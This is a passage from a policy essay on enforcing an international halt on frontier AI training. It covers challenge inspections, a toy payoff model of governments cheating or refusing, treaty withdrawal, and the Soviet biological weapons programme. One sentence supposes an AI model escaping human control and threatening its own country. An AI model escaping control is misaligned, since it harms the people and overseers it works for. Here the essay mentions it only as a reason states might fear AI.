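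The draft's best remedy for secrecy is the challenge inspection. If the council has credible information, it can order a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who may report only what is relevant to the agreement. No state would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Like the inspection at Dammam, this procedure can test a charge without exposing an informant. But an empty building proves only that the work is not happening there, and neither article specifies what the accuser owes if the inspectors find nothing, a question China and the United States quarrelled over in 1993.

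A state found in violation could face extra monitoring, the loss of its chips or sanctions. The council could also recommend "protective actions", including pre-emptive ones, which the draft justifies as self-defence. The procedure is meant to be quick enough that governments will wait for a ruling before acting, though according to the commentary no agreement can make them wait. A government that fears a strike has a reason to hide its work even if its public is calm, as the histories of Iraq and Iran suggest. The threat of a strike might deter violations, but it might also make any that still occur harder to find.

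Scher and colleagues write that the agreement could fail if members run secret state-backed AI projects or if countries outside it develop AI themselves. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project but are less confident about small ones.

### Three possible answers, with invented numbers

A government ordered to halt AI training because of evidence it cannot see can comply, continue training in secret or refuse openly. A simple calculation shows how anger and disbelief affect this choice differently. The numbers are invented, and only the comparison between the options matters.

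Complying costs the government D, the domestic price of yielding to a foreign demand. Covert continuation gives it a model worth 12. It still pays D, because it has to yield in public, and it runs a 40% risk of discovery and a penalty of 12. If the danger is real, the work also does 10 units of harm. Officials believe this with probability q, so they expect harm of 10q. Open refusal gives the government a slightly better model, worth 14, because its engineers need not hide. It also brings R, the political gain from a rally, but a penalty of 15 is certain and the danger is the same. The values are therefore:

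- comply: −D
- continue covertly: 12 − D − 0.4 × 12 − 10q
- refuse openly: 14 + R − 15 − 10q

For q, the table uses 0.6 and 0.9, the beliefs that a bare charge and a documented one produced in the opening section's example.

| Situation | D | R | q | Comply | Continue covertly | Refuse openly | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials convinced, public calm | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | −3 | −4.8 | −8 | Comply |
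| Officials doubtful, public calm | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | −3 | −1.8 | −5 | Continue covertly |
| Officials doubtful, public angry | 7 | 6 | 0.6 | −7 | −5.8 | −1 | Refuse openly |
| Officials convinced, public angry | 7 | 6 | 0.9 | −7 | −8.8 | −4 | Refuse openly |

A government that pretends to comply looks just as weak at home as one that really complies, so D lowers both values equally and public anger doesn't affect the choice between them. With these numbers, covert continuation beats compliance whenever q is below 0.72. Public anger does make open refusal more attractive, because refusing avoids D and gains R. Refusal beats covert continuation whenever D and R add up to more than 8.2, whatever officials believe about the danger.

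Secrecy can therefore do harm in two ways. Officials who cannot see the evidence may doubt the danger and cheat, and a public that cannot see it may push the government to defy the order. If the public is calm, the sender could solve the problem by privately showing officials its evidence, which moves them from the second row to the first. If the public is already angry, the same briefing moves them from the third row to the fourth, where refusal is still the best choice.

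The surveys give little reason to expect a value of R as high as 6, because sanctions alone produced no clear rally in the Russian or Indian experiments. Weiss and Dafoe's experiments suggest that a Chinese government could keep D low by denouncing the sender while giving way. If these results carry over to a halt, the second row is a more likely danger than the third, and sceptical officials matter more than angry crowds. This is only an inference, because none of the respondents had heard a charge based on secret evidence.

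If better detection raises the risk of discovery from 40% to 60%, covert continuation in the second row falls to −4.2 and compliance becomes the best choice, even though officials still doubt the danger. But better detection does not deter open refusal, because there is nothing to discover. Scher and colleagues make the same point about their draft, which relies on export controls and penalties to deal with open violations.

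The example treats anger and disbelief as separate, but they may not be. Officials also hear the claim of a foreign plot, and a leader who repeats it for public effect may end up with advisers who believe it, so angry speeches could lower q over time. The example also assumes the government holds a single belief, though its scientists, generals and diplomats may disagree about the danger.

### Leaving a halt instead of cheating

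A government that no longer accepts a halt might also withdraw from it lawfully. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how a limit on training could end. Finke assumes that states cannot remotely shut down one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. On that assumption, a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs.

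Finke recommends letting a state withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because a country outside the agreement might suddenly catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member could respond before its rival had finished building. Only about 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months.

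Suppose that in the worked example a government could lawfully withdraw, and would lose 11 by doing so, compared with 15 by defying the order. Doubtful officials with a calm public would now leave openly (−1) rather than cheat (−1.8), while convinced officials would still comply (−3, against −4 for leaving). The doubtful officials would continue the work, but other governments would know about it and could prepare. If leaving meant a much smaller loss, even convinced officials would leave. Governments can also disagree about whether an exit is lawful. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

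A target will also want to know when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues say it might last for decades, until researchers have shown over many years that they can control advanced AI. Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed lists conditions for ending the whole treaty. He proposes a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely go on. He also warns that someone might try to keep the limits in place after they were no longer necessary. A government that is behind in AI would readily suspect the leading country of this. Iraqi leaders came to think that sanctions would continue whatever they did, and then saw little reason to cooperate.

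Finke, too, expects states to tolerate more if they believe in the danger. He argues that governments accepted the IAEA's intrusive inspections because they feared nuclear war, and that governments that strongly feared AI would worry less about their sovereignty. He assumes that the signatories of a halt would fear AI roughly as much as states feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that the American government does not yet fear AI that much.

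### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows that a state can continue forbidden work on a huge scale without any nationalist backlash. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. Soon after signing, Soviet leaders expanded their own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

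Soviet citizens had nothing to be angry about, because their government had helped negotiate the treaty and praised it in public, and no foreign power was ordering it to close a particular laboratory. Because the programme was secret, R was also close to zero.

Weak verification explains much of the choice. The convention created no inspectorate, so the Soviet leaders could expect to escape discovery for years. If the risk of discovery in the worked example drops from 40% to 10%, even officials who are certain of the danger do better by continuing in secret than by complying. An unverified promise to stop training AI would create a similar temptation, though large data centres are harder to hide than laboratories.

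The Soviet case also exposes a gap in the example. The scientists accepted that germs were dangerous, which was why the army wanted them, but doubted that the Americans had stopped their own weapons programme. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director and moved to the United States in 1992, described this in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). When he was a young officer, the KGB told him about the treaty and said that the Americans were lying about complying with it. He and his colleagues believed this and thought President Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Alibek changed his mind only after he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and found no weapons programme.

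Alibek was writing for Western readers, and a belief that the Americans were cheating makes his own work look more excusable. It is also unclear whether the leaders who approved the programme believed what the KGB told its recruits. But the story of a foreign plot evidently helped the programme recruit and keep scientists who might otherwise have objected, even though it was told only to a small group in secret, without newspapers or rallies.

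Suppose the convinced officials in the first row also think there is a 50% chance that the sender is secretly training its own models, and count falling behind a cheat as a loss of 6. Compliance then drops from −3 to −6. If covert continuation keeps them level with the sender, it stays at −4.8 and becomes the best choice. Proof that AI is dangerous would not change this result, because these officials already believe it. They need evidence that the sender has stopped too. Scher and colleagues predict this suspicion on both sides, with China assuming that the United States is hiding chips and the United States assuming the same about China.

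Foreign accusations came later and did not end the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States raised the outbreak publicly in 1980, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and accused Washington of slander. By then the programme had been expanding for several years, so neither the accusation nor the lack of proof can have caused the Soviet government to conceal it.

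Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1990 the American and British ambassadors privately accused Mikhail Gorbachev's government of running it. The government denied it, then let Western experts visit several sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them and hid much of the work. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme's existence in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

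The private approach kept D low, since Soviet leaders could have closed the laboratories without appearing to obey anyone. They continued to hide them, although the approach did get foreign experts into the buildings, which years of public accusation had not done. The new channel between Washington and Beijing would allow a similar private warning about a training run and would probably prevent some public quarrels. Judging by the Soviet case, such a warning would not by itself persuade a government to give up work it still wanted.

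### Why a government might stop anyway

Leaders may have their own reasons to fear a dangerous AI. A state that makes anthrax can hope to use it only on an enemy, but a model that escapes human control would first threaten the country that trained it. In the example, officials who fear their own model enough reach a q of 0.9 without seeing any foreign evidence. Xi's remark in Shenzhen about human control suggests that Chinese leaders take at least part of this danger seriously.

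But fear of AI doesn't always lead a government to support a halt. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, was worried in September about what foreign models could do to Chinese infrastructure. A leader who mainly fears the other country's AI will want better models of his own, and a warning from abroad may make him want them more. Evidence about the target country's own model would therefore help most.

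The target's developers may already have that evidence, because they can test their model every day. A sender could describe a test instead of disclosing how it learned about the danger, and the developers could run the test. If the model failed, the target's government would have proof from its own citizens, and the claim of a foreign plot would be harder to sustain. Bessent's proposal to exchange testing methods could prepare for this, since engineers are more likely to trust a test they have used before.

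This solution has weaknesses. A company that has spent billions on a model may not want to show its government a bad result. Describing a test could also reveal a dangerous capability to people who want to copy it. And a shared test might establish what a model can do but leave open whether that justifies stopping its training, as the dispute over Fable 5 suggests.

A halt would probably meet less resistance if it also bound the government ordering it. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China stop together and inspect each other, and they accept that this gives up the American lead. Amodei's September proposal, by contrast, would have left American chip controls in place. A Chinese official could still object that the Scher draft bans new training but not existing services, so the better American models would stay in use. American developers are about seven months ahead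 by Finke's figures.

Equal rules alone may not be enough. The Biological Weapons Convention bound the United States and the Soviet Union equally, but Soviet scientists still thought they were the only ones being asked to obey it. Letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, as the draft does, would therefore matter as much to Beijing's compliance as any proof about a Chinese model. The draft could weaken that reassurance by allowing lighter monitoring of sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and its commentary acknowledges that states may see such differences as unfair.

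Even a fair bargain between Washington and Beijing would look different to other countries. Both powers might order the French or Indian government to stop a training run because of intelligence that they had seen and it had not. Joint backing would make the charge more credible, because two rivals seldom have the same reason to invent one, but it could also make the order look like an attempt by the two leading countries to keep everyone else behind. In an experiment by Blauberger and colleagues, Hungarians and Poles liked sanctions least when nearly every other EU government supported them.
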